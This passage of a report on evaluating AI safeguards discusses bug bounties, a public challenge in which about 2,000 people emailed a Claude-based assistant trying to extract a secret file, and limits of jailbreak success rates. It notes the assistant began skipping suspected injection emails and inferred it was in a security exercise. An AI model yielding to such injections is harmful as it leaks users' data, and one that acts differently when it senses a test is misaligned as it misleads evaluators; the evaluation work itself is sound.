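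Expert hours also measure compliance rather than damage. AISI cautions that compliance may not reflect risk, because a model's answers may be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use.

Bug bounties can suggest a minimum cost for an attack. If a $20,000 prize goes unclaimed after participants search seriously, finding an attack probably takes more than $20,000 worth of their effort. The bounty results for Anthropic's newer classifiers, described earlier, were encouraging by this measure, though experts outside the programme still broke one of the systems.

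The size of the prize also affects how hard people try. One extortionist in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from companies he had also broken into. Another criminal tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for a single company's data, at least 300 times the larger bounty. The effort that an ordinary bounty attracts may therefore be a poor guide to what such a criminal would spend.

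### Six thousand emails to one assistant

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, June 2026) describes a public challenge run by the developer Fernando Irarrázaval. Anyone could email an AI assistant that held a secret file and try to make it reveal the contents. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short set of instructions against prompt injection. About 2,000 people made some 6,000 attempts, and all failed.

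At the success rate of Gray Swan's 2025 contest with AISI, 6,000 attempts would have produced about 200 successes. BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that one attempt in ten got past basic guardrails in a vendor's March 2025 challenge.

If every email had the same independent chance of success, zero successes in 6,000 would put that chance below 0.05% with 95% confidence. A million similar emails would then produce fewer than 500 leaks on average. Zero successes in 15 attempts would only rule out rates above about 18%.

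However, the emails were not independent. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026), an earlier account of the first 4,000 emails, mentions one person who sent 20 variations in four minutes. If the 6,000 emails contained only 100 distinct ideas, the upper bound on the chance that a new idea works would be about 3%.

The assistant was also unusually suspicious. After a few hundred attacks, it began skipping emails it considered probable injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it noted in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. A deployed assistant might receive one malicious message among hundreds of ordinary ones, without that warning. It would also have to keep answering the ordinary messages, and the challenge didn't measure whether this assistant still could.

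Most participants made one-shot attempts. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the assistant would be more dangerous than one who sent 20 variations at once. He would have liked the assistant to answer every email, but that would have cost too much. The model's reading and writing still cost him $500, or about eight cents per attempt, while the attackers paid almost nothing. Google also suspended the assistant's account because of the volume of messages, so the rate limit in this case affected the defender.

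The result covers one model in one role. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.6 resisted every injection attempt in a constrained coding task but often failed to when it operated a graphical interface. Willison concludes that developers' training has made prompt injection much harder, but he still advises against using such a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage.

### Scores and later incidents

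No published study appears to compare models' attack success rates with the incidents that followed their release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes more generally that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites error-prone models whose benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable ones.

Anthropic's threat report contains a crude comparison of this kind. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse it describes involved the Fable or Mythos models, which have the company's strongest safeguards. We would expect this if robustness scores predicted misuse. But attackers may also have avoided those models because of their price or limited availability, or used them without being detected.

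A proper study would have to account for changes in detection in particular, because incident counts depend on it. Guru and colleagues found that the share of medium- or higher-risk accounts rose from 33% to 56% within their year of data, and they concede that better detection may have contributed. A proper study would also need data on how many people tried and failed. OpenAI had reported disrupting over 40 malicious networks by October 2025, but nobody can calculate a success rate from that total without the number of attempts.

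On present evidence, results at matched attacker budgets are most useful for ranking systems, and the differences between models are often large. In preliminary runs, Timm and colleagues had substantial success against Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but little against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They could give human labelers equal numbers of successes and failures for the first pair, but had so few successes against the second that they used a random sample instead. Zhipu's move away from Fable is a small sign that real attackers also notice such differences.

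Even rankings can mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that judges can make more mistakes on one system's answers than on another's. Suppose two systems both give harmful answers to 10% of requests, and the judge catches all of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the first system's harmless answers and 12% of the second's, the measured rates are 11.8% and 20.8%. The test requests may also not represent real harm well. In one test set that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss, Llama 2 7B complied with 31% of supposedly forbidden requests without any attack, perhaps because many were not very harmful. And a ranking for biological misuse may not hold for other subjects. Davies notes that a model can look very robust in its system card and still produce toxic text that people post online soon after its release.

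Estimates of how much effort an attack takes have weaker support, but they are useful as orders of magnitude. The difference between ten minutes and seven hours of expert time is too large to be an artifact of the method, and it affects which attackers will bother. Such an estimate applies to the first person who finds the attack, and it no longer holds once someone publishes a working jailbreak.

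Forecasts of harm have the least support, because the test doesn't measure the number of attackers, their patience or the damage they could do. A developer sees its own traffic, so it could start with a more modest forecast of how many attacks will get past its safeguards in the next month, then check it by auditing a random sample of conversations.
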